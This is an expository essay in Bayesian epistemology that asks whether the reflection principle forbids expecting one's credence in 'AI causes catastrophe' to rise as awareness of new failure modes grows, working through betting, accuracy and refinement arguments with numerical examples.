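# The reflection principle and coarse propositions such as "AI causes catastrophe" when awareness grows

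## The question and the concepts it uses

The reflection principle is a norm in Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that treats degrees of belief as probabilities. It requires a person's current probability for a claim to equal the average of the probabilities they might later give it, weighted by how likely each is. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen introduced the principle under this name in 1984.

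Consider someone who gives the proposition "AI causes catastrophe" a probability of 0.10. They can name some ways it might happen, such as an engineered pathogen or a military system that starts a war by mistake, and they know that people will think of others. They also suspect that every addition to the list will make catastrophe look somewhat likelier. The question is whether they may expect their probability to rise. If they can already see that 0.10 will turn out too low, they have a reason to raise it today. Yet it also seems sensible to admit that their list is incomplete and that most of the missing items would raise the probability.

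### Credence and awareness

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* models a person's credences as a function that assigns a number to each proposition the person has an opinion about. The function is a probability function if it assigns 1 to tautologies and 0 to contradictions, and if the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B whenever A and B exclude each other. The propositions form an algebra, so a person with credences in A and B also has credences in "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". A proposition outside the algebra has no credence, not even 0, because a credence of 0 is an opinion about an idea the person has considered.

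A coarse proposition is one that can come true in a great many ways. "AI causes catastrophe" (C) is an example, and a failure mode is one specific way in which C could come true. A person can have a credence in a coarse proposition without listing all the ways it could come true. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, give the example of a commuter choosing between driving and cycling to work, who can assign a probability to an unusual incident on the road without specifying whether cars will collide or magpies will swoop on cyclists.

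Awareness growth, as de Canson defines it in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), is coming to entertain propositions of which one was previously unaware. Pettigrew contrasts it with learning evidence. Suppose a person sorts political views into liberal, centrist and conservative, and has credences of 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12 that their friend Jan falls into each category. On learning that Jan is not a conservative, the person drops that option and scales up the other two in proportion, to 3/5 and 2/5. Bayesians call this conditionalization, in which the new credence in a proposition is the old credence in it given the evidence. Now suppose the person learns nothing about Jan but acquires the concept "leftist". The person now has a fourth option, but no old credence in it to conditionalize.

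The gap in awareness may be deep or trivial. Early industrialists lacked the science to think of a global greenhouse effect, while someone choosing a career may just overlook health. Steele and Stefánsson count both as limited awareness because in both cases the person could not, at that moment, factor the possibility into a decision. This broad definition suits C, because some failure modes may need concepts that nobody has yet, and others may already be described in papers that the person in the example has not read.

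Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two kinds of awareness growth with the case of a tenant who is thinking of buying a flat. At first the tenant considers only whether the rent will go up or not. Then it occurs to the tenant that the landlord might sell, which fits neither possibility. This is expansion, where the new possibility lies outside all those considered before. Later the tenant hears about higher interest rates, which would matter to a buyer, and divides the possibilities that involve buying into versions with and without the higher rates. This is refinement, where an old possibility is split into finer ones.

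De Canson denies that expansion is a separate kind of awareness growth. Suppose someone holding a wrapped book wonders whether it contains a novel or poems, then hears of short stories for the first time. Many writers would call this expansion. On de Canson's view, "something other than a novel or poems" was a possibility all along, and learning of short stories divided it. A catch-all is a proposition that stands for cases one cannot yet describe. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person can make sense of a catch-all covering every other way the world might be, but they accept a more modest one for possibilities the person suspects they have left out. The disagreement bears on C because a newly conceived failure mode might divide something the person had already counted under C, or it might lie outside it.

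### What the principle requires

Write P for a person's present credences and p_t for the credences the same person will have at a later time t. In its conditional form the reflection principle is:

P(A | p_t(A) = r) = r

In words, one's credence in A, on the supposition that one's later credence in A will be r, should be r. If the possible later credences are r₁ to rₙ, the law of total probability splits the present credence into parts:

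P(A) = Σ P(p_t(A) = rᵢ) × P(A | p_t(A) = rᵢ)

By the principle, the last factor is just rᵢ. So:

P(A) = Σ rᵢ × P(p_t(A) = rᵢ)

The right-hand side is the expected later credence. A person who thinks their later credence in C is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.16 should have a credence of 0.10 now. Steele and Stefánsson call this "no expected change".

"Expected" here means the probability-weighted average, so reflection allows a credence to move in a predictable direction as long as the average of its possible future values equals its current value. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith imagines a reader who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. The reader can be 99% sure that their credence will rise to 1, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall to 0, so the average is still 0.99.

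Versions of the reflection principle predate van Fraassen's 1984 paper, "Belief and the Will". Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, notes that he proposed a nearly equivalent principle in 1978, as did Goldstein in 1983, and finds the idea all but explicit in Bruno de Finetti's work of 1937. The principle is still used well outside epistemology. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026), for example, derives the same averaging formula for a gambler considering their own future probabilities. Spohn states the principle for possible earlier and later credences over one fixed algebra of propositions. Awareness growth changes the set of propositions, so a defender of reflection has to show that the principle still holds.

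A story in van Fraassen's *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995) shows much of the reflection principle's appeal. At 6 p.m. a weather forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain the next day. The forecaster will update overnight by following written procedures. Someone checks the procedures and finds that the 8 a.m. forecast will put the chance below 20%, whatever data come in. The evening forecast is therefore defective, and one can tell this without waiting for the weather. Listeners who must decide about an umbrella at 6 p.m. want the best available estimate of the morning forecast, which cannot be 50%. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions that person might later hold.

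That requirement sounds weaker than the averaging formula, since it mentions only a range. For a person with precise credences, van Fraassen nevertheless derives the exact principle from it by applying it to a well-chosen quantity, q:

- If the later credence in A is anything other than r, q is 0.
- If the later credence is r, q is 1 − r when A is true and −r when A is false.

Provided the person will know their own credence at the later time, their expectation of q will then be 0 in every case. The range of later expectations is a single point, so the present expectation of q must be 0 as well:

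(1 − r) × P(A and p_t(A) = r) − r × P(not A and p_t(A) = r) = 0

Rearranging gives P(A | p_t(A) = r) = r, as long as the person gives some positive probability to ending up at r.

Reflection also fits the standard account of learning. Suppose a person will learn exactly one item from a list of mutually exclusive and exhaustive pieces of evidence, and will conditionalize on it. By probability theory alone, their present credence is then an average of their possible later ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates this with the witch trials that the confessor Friedrich Spee observed. The court took it as proof of guilt if the accused woman ran, and also if she stayed, because the devil must have detained her. A judge who will be surer of guilt whatever happens ought to be surer already. A person who expects every new failure mode to raise C seems to be in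 a similar position, unless they might also think of something, or fail to think of something, that would lower it.

Some philosophers read the principle as a rule of deference, on which one treats one's later self as an expert. Spohn traces this reading to Haim Gaifman. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, derives a version of the principle from a general account of how to respond to advisors, with one's future self as the advisor. Deference makes sense when the later self has learned something, and much less sense when that self is forgetful, drugged or prejudiced, as Spohn and many others have noted. According to Briggs (2009), who states the limits more exactly, a person who is nearly certain that they will keep conditionalizing should come close to obeying reflection.

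Carlsmith applied the constraint to AI. In an earlier report, he had estimated a 5% probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070, and a 65% probability that people would build the relevant kind of advanced system by then. These figures imply roughly an 8% chance of catastrophe given that such systems exist. Carlsmith soon realised that he expected his estimate to be well above 8% if he actually encountered such systems, and he judged the original 5% too low. He had already thought about the development that he expected to raise his estimate. It is less clear what to do when the rise would come from ideas one has not had.

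### The example of 0.10

The person whose credence in C is 0.10 might assign 0.07 to catastrophe through the failure modes they can name and 0.03 to a catch-all, "AI causes catastrophe in a way I have not conceived". The remaining 0.90 goes to there being no AI catastrophe.

Now someone describes a new failure mode, G. The person might take 0.01 out of the 0.03 and give it to G, which leaves 0.02 for ways still unconceived and keeps C at 0.10. Or they might give G a credence of 0.02 and leave the 0.03 unchanged, reasoning that one surprise suggests more will follow. C would then rise to 0.12, and the credence in no catastrophe would fall to 0.88. (Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that awareness growth leaves the ratios between old credences unchanged, would rule out this second response.) The person in the puzzle suspects that they will usually respond the second way. If that suspicion brings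 their expected later credence to 0.12, reflection requires a credence of 0.12 today. The same reasoning then applies to 0.12, and to any other credence they still expect to raise.

All this concerns C. It would be much harder to say anything similar about G, because before anyone has formulated G, the person has no credence in it to compare with a later one. C is in the algebra both before and after, so the person can ask today what their credence in C will be next year. They can also have views on the answer, perhaps because they remember how earlier discoveries moved them. Steele and Stefánsson rely on the point that one can predict how a new idea may affect one's credences in propositions already in view without foreseeing the idea itself. Their restricted version of the principle, Awareness Reflection, covers cases in which greater awareness is the only change, and they support it with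 a betting argument. G, like any failure mode, is by definition a way for C to be true, so C appears to have included G before anyone thought of it.

This argument can be resisted at several points. Perhaps the person who said 0.10 had a narrower claim in mind that never included G. Someone who says "I expect the number to rise" may mean only that a rise is more likely than a fall, not that the average later number is higher. The 0.03 is also questionable because it assigns a precise probability to possibilities the person cannot describe, yet without such a figure there may be no definite expected later credence for today's number to equal. Imprecise credences, which represent a person's opinion by a set of probability functions instead of one, make this problem worse. The later self may be at 0.12 only because a vivid new scenario was frightening. The meaning of "catastrophe" may also shift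 as people describe new kinds of harm, in which case the 0.10 and the 0.12 could be credences in different propositions.

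## The argument that reflection still binds the coarse proposition

The argument against expecting a rise uses only the person's present credence in C and their credences about what their later credence in C will be:

1. C is in the person's algebra now, so P(C) has a value.
2. Reports such as "my credence in C at time t will be 0.20" are in the algebra too. Write Rᵢ for the report that the later credence will be rᵢ. The person gives each of a finite number of reports a positive probability and is sure that exactly one of them is true.
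3. Reflection links C to the reports: P(C | Rᵢ) = rᵢ.
4. The law of total probability then makes P(C) equal to Σ P(Rᵢ) × rᵢ, the expected later credence in C.
5. So a person who obeys reflection cannot have an expected later credence in C above their present one.

Suppose the person at 0.10 thinks that a year of reading about AI is equally likely to leave them at 0.10 or to take them to 0.20. Their expected later credence is 0.15, so they violate reflection. For at least one report, their credence in C given that report must be lower than the number in it, because otherwise their overall credence would be at least 0.15. In this example, their credence in C is 0.10 given either report, which is too low for the report of 0.20.

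None of the five steps mentions a failure mode. A report contains only the later number, not its cause, so the report of 0.20 could come true because of G or some quite different scenario. The same argument about G itself would fail at step 1. The statistician Michael Goldstein made the general point in a passage that Huttegger quotes in *Reflection* (2017). Goldstein wrote that people may be unable to describe how or why their beliefs will change, but coherence still guides what they can now say about the change.

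Step 4 is mathematics. The disputable steps are the claims that the person has credences in the reports and that reflection holds when the later credence comes from greater awareness.

### Awareness Reflection

Steele and Stefánsson argue for reflection under awareness growth with the example of someone choosing between a trip to the beach and a day on the couch with a television series. This person has a credence of 0.4 that it will be sunny, 0.4 that it will be cloudy, and 0.2 that it will be some other kind of weather, which they suspect they have left out but cannot name (in this case, mist). Suppose they expect to become more confident that it will be neither sunny nor cloudy once they think of the missing possibility. Steele and Stefánsson think this person should raise that credence above 0.2 straight away. The later self has the same evidence, reasons equally well and has thought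 of one more possibility, so it is hard to see why anyone would prefer the current self's opinion.

To state the principle formally, let P⁺ be a possible later credence function. Let S be the proposition that the person's credences at time t will be P⁺ and that, apart from being more aware, they will be just as rational and just as informed as they are now. Awareness Reflection then says, for every proposition A in the present algebra:

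P(A | S) = P⁺(A)

P⁺ covers only the present algebra. By time t the person will also have a credence in G, but S doesn't mention that credence, so they can consider S without having the concept of G.

S also includes the condition that only awareness changes. Steele and Stefánsson call anything that breaks this condition an epistemic interference, and the principle does not apply when one occurs. Their examples are a mind-altering drug and an arts festival so overwhelming that the visitor comes home with a fundamentally different outlook, neither better nor worse than the old one.

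The condition is hard to meet for C, because people rarely learn of a new failure mode without also gaining other evidence. They often learn of one from a paper that also reports an experiment, or from a colleague whose concern is itself some evidence. The later self is then better informed as well as more aware, and S is false. This doesn't justify expecting a rise, since a self with more awareness and more good evidence looks like an even better guide. But it suggests that pure awareness growth, where a person just thinks for longer and G occurs to them, may be uncommon. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, apply the same idea to how a person values outcomes, such as those of becoming a parent, and they concede that their principle may rarely apply. They still recommend it as a way to deliberate, by asking how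 someone with the same beliefs and preferences but greater awareness would judge the matter.

Steele and Stefánsson answer the objection that nobody can reason about ideas they cannot describe. They reply that one can predict an idea's effect without foreseeing the idea. Past experience can support such a prediction. In their example, a policy-maker considering solar radiation management, a technique for countering climate change, may expect its unforeseen consequences to be bad because those of earlier major technologies were. Someone thinking about C could use their own record in the same way. Suppose they have met ten new failure modes since they first gave C a probability, and raised that probability after eight and lowered it after two. That record contains nothing about G, but it gives them some basis for credences in the reports. It may be a poor guide, for instance if the most worrying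 failure modes were also the easiest to think of, but all forecasts from past experience have this weakness.

### A sure loss from an expected rise

Steele and Stefánsson also adapt van Fraassen's betting argument for reflection. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person finds individually acceptable but that together guarantee a loss. Steele and Stefánsson work through the case in which a person's credence given the report is higher than their later credence. If the person instead expects their credence to rise, the bookmaker reverses the bets.

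Let R be the report "my later credence in C will be 0.20, and only my awareness will have changed". The person gives R a probability of 0.5, and their credence in C given R is 0.10. Their credence that C and R are both true is therefore 0.05. A bookmaker who knows these numbers offers three bets today:

- **Bet 1:** The person sells, for 0.05, a ticket that pays 1 if C and R are both true.
- **Bet 2:** The person sells, for 0.05, a ticket that pays 0.10 if R is false.
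- **Bet 3:** The person buys, for 0.05, a ticket that pays 0.10 if R is true.

By the person's present credences, each ticket is worth exactly its price. At time t the bookmaker checks whether R has come true. If it has, there is one more bet:

- **Bet 4:** The person buys, for 0.20, a ticket that pays 1 if C is true.

The person's credence in C is 0.20 by then, so this price is fair too. Their gains and losses are:

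| | R false | R true, C true | R true, C false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +0.05 | −0.95 | +0.05 |
| Bet 2 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Bet 3 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Bet 4 | no bet | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| **Total** | **−0.05** | **−0.05** | **−0.05** |

Bets 1 and 2 together are equivalent to selling a ticket on C for 0.10, with the sale cancelled if R is false. With bet 4, the person buys the same ticket back for 0.20. They lose 0.10 on the two transactions if R is true and nothing if R is false. Bet 3 makes the loss 0.05 in both cases. In general, the loss equals the probability of the report multiplied by the difference between the two prices.

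The bookmaker does not need to have thought of G either, because the bets depend only on whether C happens and on what the person's credence turns out to be. Betting money on a catastrophe is odd, since money might be worthless afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson allow the stakes to be dollars, units of well-being or anything else the person values in proportion to its amount. For C, the stakes must also be worth the same to the person whether or not the catastrophe happens.

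### The derivation from evidence one can name

The textbook derivation of reflection uses the standard account of learning rather than bets. In that account, a person will conditionalize on one of several pieces of evidence. *In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger 2013) begins with the case where the evidence is the result of an experiment. The possible results form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will occur.

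Suppose a laboratory is about to publish the result of a safety test, and the person thinks there is a 25% chance that the system will fail. Their credence in C is 0.22 given failure and 0.06 given a pass, so today's credence is 0.25 × 0.22 + 0.75 × 0.06 = 0.10. The conditional form of reflection also follows. Only a failure would take the person to 0.22, so the report "my later credence will be 0.22" is true exactly when the system fails. Their credence in C given that report is therefore also 0.22.

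In this setting reflection is a theorem. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) calls the norm Qualified Reflection. It applies to people who are certain they will conditionalize on true evidence. The proof also assumes that they know their own credences and that their possible evidence forms a partition.

This derivation does not work for unforeseen scenarios. Halpern (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, points out that van Fraassen's version assumes a fixed set of possible worlds, with each piece of evidence a subset of that set. Huttegger likewise requires that the person can already express anything they might update on, because the conditional probabilities are otherwise undefined. A person who has not yet conceived of G therefore cannot plan to move to P(C | G) on learning G.

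The person could try using a vaguer proposition that is already in their algebra, such as "I will conceive of at least one new failure mode this year." Perhaps their credence in C given this proposition is 0.11. If G then occurs to them, conditionalizing on the vague proposition takes them to 0.11, but considering G itself may take them to 0.20 or 0.09, depending on what G is. No plan made in today's terms can specify which of these credences they should adopt.

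Failure modes would also make an awkward partition even if the person could list them, because they do not exclude one another. Someone might think of G alone or together with another scenario. According to Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, the theorems behind the betting arguments for conditionalization require the assumption that any two different things one might learn are incompatible.

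### Black-box learning

The philosopher Brian Skyrms used the term "black-box learning" for changes of belief where the person cannot say what they will learn. Huttegger gives three examples: unexpected information, an experience the person's language is too crude to describe, and simply thinking about a topic. The last is close to how people come up with failure modes.

The black-box model replaces the list of possible evidence with a variable Y, which stands for the person's later credence in C. The possible worlds must be detailed enough to give Y a value in each, and the person must already understand propositions such as "Y = 0.20". These propositions are the reports from step 2. They exclude one another and cover every case, so they form the partition that a list of failure modes could not provide.

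However, reflection no longer follows from the person's plan to conditionalize. When they could name the evidence, that plan ensured that their credence given each report would match the number in the report. In the black-box model, they could arrive at 0.20 in worlds where, judged by their present credences, 0.10 would be right. Huttegger notes that the match needs a separate justification. The betting argument is one. Huttegger's own argument shows that, for a broad class of inaccuracy measures, a person minimises the expected inaccuracy of their later credence by making it equal to their present conditional credence.

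Squared error, the square of the distance between a credence and the truth (1 if C is true, 0 if it is false), is a simple measure to try this on. Given R, the person's present credence in C is 0.10. The expected squared error of each later credence is then:

- at 0.20: 0.10 × 0.8² + 0.90 × 0.2² = 0.100
- at 0.10: 0.10 × 0.9² + 0.90 × 0.1² = 0.090

Judged by the person's present credences, moving to 0.20 would make their opinion about C less accurate. So they cannot consistently hold these credences and also say that greater awareness will improve that opinion by taking it to 0.20. This conflict exists even if no bookmaker offers them a bet.

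Spohn treats reflection as a constraint on every change of belief that the person regards as an improvement, whatever learning rule produces it. For Spohn, tracing the change to a specific piece of evidence is "welcome, but not required".

Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, gives this idea a mathematical form by asking when one could represent a change of belief as conditionalization in some richer algebra, even if the richer propositions lie beyond the person's concepts. The answer is that one can do so exactly when the present credences are a weighted average of the possible later ones. Suppose the present credence in C is 0.10 and the possible later ones are 0.20 and 0.04. Weights of 0.375 and 0.625 give the right average. To build the richer algebra, divide both C and "not C" according to whether some further proposition X is true:

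| | X true | X false |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| Not C | 0.300 | 0.600 |

The credence in C is 0.20 given X and 0.04 given "not X". Someone with the concept of X could therefore have reached either number by ordinary learning. If the only possible later credences were 0.12 and 0.20, no weighted average of them would equal 0.10, so no proposition like X could exist.

This result is limited because it allows any weights that average the possible later credences to the current one. A person whose credence is now 0.10, and who thinks later credences of 0.20 and 0.04 equally likely, passes the test with weights of 0.375 and 0.625, even though their expected later credence is 0.12. The result therefore rules out a certain rise, but ruling out an expected rise requires the weights to equal the person's own probabilities for the reports. Huttegger shows that they must be equal if the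 reports are in the algebra and the later self will be certain which one is true.

Huttegger takes failing the test as at least a first indication that no learning supports the change. A defender of the expected rise could answer that thinking of G is not learning that anything is true, so one should not expect a proposition to represent it. That answer would be enough if the person only gained a credence in G. But the person also treats G as a reason to change their mind about C, an old question, and it is less clear why that change should be exempt from the standards for learning. Passing the test proves little by itself. Huttegger describes two possible later selves who each give a probability of 0.9 to the other being the actual one, and a change to these badly mistaken selves can still pass.

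### What a sure loss proves

Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, denies that the loss is sure, because the bookmaker has to know at time t whether R is true. Suppose R is true, but the bookmaker misjudges the person's credence and does not offer bet 4. If C is false, the person ends up 0.15 ahead on the other three bets. Having the person tell the bookmaker their credence does not solve this, because people also make mistakes about their own credences. Rescorla also proves that someone who obeys the probability axioms and conditionalizes is safe from a sure loss even if they violate reflection, provided that the bets allow for both sides becoming certain of false evidence.

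This proof does not settle the case of C, because it concerns evidence from a partition that the person can name, and Rescorla leaves open what happens when someone acquires new concepts. The objection to the bookmaker's knowledge still applies to C. A person who writes down their estimates, as Carlsmith did, makes the bookmaker's job easier, but a written figure can still differ from the person's actual credence. The accuracy argument avoids this difficulty because it involves no bookmaker.

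The betting argument may also prove too much. According to Briggs, it requires that the credence given the report has a definite value, that the later credence will have one too, and that the report has a positive probability. (Steele and Stefánsson offer a weaker version of Awareness Reflection for people whose credence given the report has no definite value.) None of these conditions concerns the quality of the later opinion. Someone who may be about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly is right to think now that they could not fly, even on the supposition that they will later be 99% sure of it. Yet a bookmaker could use the same kind of bets against them. *Diachronic Dutch Books* discusses whether such counterexamples discredit all betting arguments of this type, including David Lewis's for conditionalization.

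Briggs answers that some Dutch books reveal incoherence while others, including the one for reflection, reveal only self-doubt. The person in the drug case loses because they expect to bet badly later, though nothing is wrong with their present beliefs. The condition that only awareness changes is meant to rule out this explanation for C. The argument therefore depends heavily on that condition and on the informal idea behind it, that a more aware self is a better guide. Without them, the loss of 0.05 would be no reason to give up 0.10.

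Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, calls the betting argument for reflection fallacious. One objection, which Briggs reports and Isaac Levi also raised, is that a person who foresees the whole series of bets will refuse the early ones. Refusing would save the 0.05, but the person would still value the ticket at 0.10 given R while expecting to value the same ticket at 0.20 if R comes true. Maher nevertheless holds that, under suitable conditions, going through with a change of belief that violates reflection is irrational. On that view, the mistake may be the later move to 0.20 rather than today's 0.10.

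The bets do not show which of the two numbers is wrong. The person could raise their credence in C given R from 0.10 to 0.20, which takes today's credence in C to 0.15 if their other numbers stay the same. Or they could resolve to stay at 0.10 when the next failure mode comes up, on the grounds that they had already allowed for failure modes they had not thought of. Huttegger reads the betting arguments in a similarly modest way, as binding only people who consider their own future changes of belief rational. Someone who expects to reach 0.20 just by thinking of more possibilities, and believes that this would be right, cannot resolve to stay at 0.10 and has to raise their credence today.

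## Whether an unforeseen scenario was already part of the coarse proposition

The argument against expecting a rise works only if G falls inside the C that is already in the person's algebra. It seems obvious that G does, since it is a way for AI to cause catastrophe, and De Canson's account of awareness growth supports this reading. Steele and Stefánsson's model also allows, at least for some people, a reading on which G falls outside C. On that reading, the person had in mind only the failure modes they could describe when they gave C a credence of 0.10. Their later credence would then concern a wider claim, so the two credences need not be equal.

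### The refinement view

De Canson holds that awareness growth always splits propositions the person already had, and calls this the refinement view. In orthodox Bayesianism, an algebra that contains a proposition also contains its negation, and the space of possibilities is everything that is possible in some objective sense, such as logical possibility, whether or not the person has thought of it. The refinement view follows from these two features. So the person with the wrapped book already had the proposition "something other than a novel or poems". On hearing of short stories, they could divide it and tell apart possibilities they used to lump together.

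Applied to AI, the view implies that every possible world belongs to either C or "not C". AI causes catastrophe in every world where G happens, so those worlds belonged to C before anyone thought of G. Thinking of G only divides C into catastrophe through G and all other AI catastrophes, without changing C itself. De Canson counts this as an advantage, because anyone who lets the space of possible worlds change has to explain how a person can keep having an opinion about the same proposition.

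The algebra automatically includes the catch-all. A person who has both C and "AI causes catastrophe in one of the ways I can describe" also has "C, but in none of those ways". They have this third proposition for the same reason that anyone who considers whether it will rain also considers whether it will stay dry, not because they added it to leave room for discoveries.

Many philosophers nevertheless think that catch-alls are defective. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of their probabilities, and Richard Bradley asked on what basis anyone could settle such a probability when we know nothing about the possibilities involved. As de Canson reconstructs the complaint, a catch-all has no content that the person can understand, so they can't tell how their evidence bears on it and can't assign it a probability. On this view, a model of rational belief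 should leave catch-alls out.

De Canson rejects the step from missing content to missing evidence. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think that it is neither a novel nor a poetry collection, without knowing what else it could be. A physicist who has studied the long history of discarded theories may reasonably expect the correct theory to be one that nobody has formulated. Someone thinking about C could likewise draw on their own record of meeting new failure modes. (Turning such evidence into a number is a further problem.)

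It is also hard to say what makes a proposition intelligible. People can't list every novel, or every book that is neither a novel nor poetry, but they would recognise examples of either equally easily. De Canson imagines hearing from a physicist that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity. A listener without training in physics understands these no better than "some other theory", yet nobody calls them catch-alls. Similarly, many people who worry that AI might cause catastrophe through an engineered pathogen could say very little about how that would happen, though the proposition sounds less empty than "AI causes catastrophe in a way I have not conceived".

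If these replies succeed, a person can have an opinion about the wide C, which includes failure modes nobody has described. But it doesn't follow that everyone who gives a probability for "AI causes catastrophe" has such an opinion.

### Possibilities built from current concepts

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, start from a person's own concepts instead of an objective space. They describe the person's awareness by a set of basic propositions, which are claims without "not", "and" or "or". A possibility is an assignment of "true" or "false" to each basic proposition. The person throws out the assignments they regard as inconsistent, and every proposition in their algebra corresponds to a set of the remaining possibilities.

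Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a trip to a cinema. A person knows that the film will be in French or German and thinks that it will be a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. If it occurs to them that the film could be a drama, they have six, and the two new ones lie outside the original four. If it occurs to them instead that the dialogue could be easy or difficult, each of the four splits and they have eight. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish the two cases by counting how many basic propositions are true in a possibility. "French drama" contains two, as "French thriller" does, so the thought of dramas expands the space. "French thriller with easy dialogue" contains three, so the thought of easy or difficult dialogue refines the space.

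"Not a thriller" corresponds only to comedies until the person thinks of dramas, and then to both. Steele and Stefánsson nevertheless treat it as the same proposition throughout. They defend this with the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who had not conceived of special relativity. The theory later changed their confidence that measurements of the speed of light would give the same result however fast the observer was moving. Steele and Stefánsson find it artificial to say that the claim about measurements became a different proposition once the theory appeared, if the aim is to describe the matter as the physicists themselves saw it.

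The model's implications for C depend on the person's basic propositions. Suppose these are "catastrophe through an AI-designed pathogen", "catastrophe through an accidental war started by AI" and "no AI catastrophe", and the person thinks exactly one is true. C is then shorthand for "pathogen or war". G is a fourth possibility, so adding it is an expansion, and C covers G only after that.

Suppose that C is basic, with "no AI catastrophe" as the alternative. Thinking of G divides C into "C, through G" and "C, but not through G". One of these is longer than the old possibility, so by Steele and Stefánsson's test this is refinement, and G was already part of C. They accept that what counts as basic may depend on the person's language. Two people could therefore give the same sentence the same credence, even though only one of them had the wide proposition.

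Steele and Stefánsson could avoid this by putting a catch-all into every algebra, as de Canson does. They decline because "every other way the world might be" only makes sense relative to a universal set of possibilities, and they don't see how a person could have access to that set without being able to describe some of its members. They concede that this worry must not rule out too much, since abstractness comes in degrees and people have credences in many propositions that they couldn't spell out.

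That concession matters for C, which is far less abstract than the catch-all they object to. To understand "some other way for AI to cause catastrophe", a person needs only the concepts of AI, causing and catastrophe, and does not have to survey everything that might be the case.

De Canson's *On Algebra Relativisation* raises a different problem for algebras built from the person's concepts. If the algebra contains only the options someone can articulate, those options make up the whole space, so their credence that one of them is true has to be 1. A filmgoer who can name only thrillers and comedies should then be willing to bet their life that the film is one or the other. That is absurd, because someone can be unable to name a third genre without believing that there isn't one. Similarly, a person who can describe only the pathogen and the war would have to be certain that any AI catastrophe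 will take one of these forms. Few people who give C a credence of 0.10 would bet their lives on that.

This objection depends on what counts as awareness. De Canson separates being able to articulate a possibility from thinking about it at the moment of decision. In their book, Steele and Stefánsson also count people as unaware when they merely overlook something familiar. On that reading, Steele and Stefánsson could answer that being offered the bet would itself remind the filmgoer that other genres might exist. But an algebra that follows a person's passing attention is unstable. De Canson thinks that most philosophers who use these models want to know what people should decide after considering everything available to them, including what has slipped their mind.

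De Canson instead lets the algebra depend on what the person takes to be possible. The filmgoer doesn't regard a third genre as impossible, so their algebra allows for one even while they aren't thinking about it. By the same standard, someone with a short list of failure modes has the wide C unless they believe no other failure mode could exist.

### Why C moves to 0.145 or stays at 0.10

Suppose first that the person's C covers only the AI catastrophes they can describe. They give these a credence of 0.10 and give 0.90 to there being no AI catastrophe. Then they think of G and give it 0.05, which leaves 0.95 for the old possibilities. If they keep the old ratio of 1 to 9, as reverse Bayesianism requires, the catastrophes they could already describe get 0.095 and no catastrophe gets 0.855. C now includes G as well, so their credence in C is 0.095 + 0.05 = 0.145.

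If C instead covered every way from the beginning and its credence stays at 0.10, the 0.05 for G is part of that 0.10.

| | Narrow C: before | Narrow C: after | Wide C: before | Wide C: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe through G | none | 0.05 | no separate credence | 0.05 |
| AI catastrophe in any other way | 0.10 | 0.095 | no separate credence | 0.05 |
| No AI catastrophe | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
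| **Credence in C** | **0.10** | **0.145** | **0.10** | **0.10** |

In general, if a person with the narrow C starts with credence c in it and gives the new failure mode credence g, their credence in C moves to c + g(1 − c). Each discovery raises that credence by taking some from "no AI catastrophe". A second failure mode with a credence of 0.05 would raise it from 0.145 to about 0.188.

The result of 0.145 depends on which ratio the person keeps fixed. Steele and Stefánsson state reverse Bayesianism only for basic propositions, excluding negations. The probabilities of C and "not C" always add up to 1, so anyone who kept the ratio between them fixed would stay at 0.10 whatever new scenarios they thought of. In the narrow case, the ratio of describable catastrophes to no catastrophe stays at 1:9, while the odds on C go from 1:9 to about 1:6.

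The wide case also assumes that C keeps its credence, which the refinement view doesn't guarantee. That view specifies which propositions the person has before and after thinking of G, but not whether G should make them more worried about C. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes two separate stages, first working out how the set of propositions changes and then how credences should respond. De Canson disagrees with Steele and Stefánsson about the first stage. Getting either 0.10 or 0.145 requires a further rule for credences. Steele and Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism as a general requirement, so on their view a person with the narrow C could rationally end up with a different credence.

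Whether the person with the narrow C has raised their credence in anything depends on how propositions are counted. Their credence in a catastrophe of the kinds they could already describe fell from 0.10 to 0.095. They had no earlier credence in "AI catastrophe of any kind, including G", which now gets 0.145. If these are two propositions, neither has risen in credence. Steele and Stefánsson count only one proposition, C, and credence in it has risen because the set of possibilities associated with it has grown. Either way, the change is compatible with reflection, because reflection restricts the changes a person expects, and this person did not expect to think of anything new.

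### People who do not suspect a gap

The person who jumps to 0.145 is totally unaware, meaning they have missed some failure modes and don't suspect it. Steele and Stefánsson insist that such people exist and that their awareness can grow by genuine expansion. This is one of their reasons for not putting a catch-all into every model. A totally unaware person doesn't take their ignorance into account when deliberating. They may expect their credence in C to change with the evidence, but they cannot expect new failure modes to raise it, because it hasn't occurred to them that there might be any.

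Someone who does suspect a gap needs a different model. Steele and Stefánsson model this person as having a "subjective" catch-all, the more modest kind that they accept. The person splits this catch-all when they think of a missing possibility. Formally this is refinement, even when it feels like discovering something entirely new. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that, in a sense, nobody can anticipate an expansion or even be open to one.

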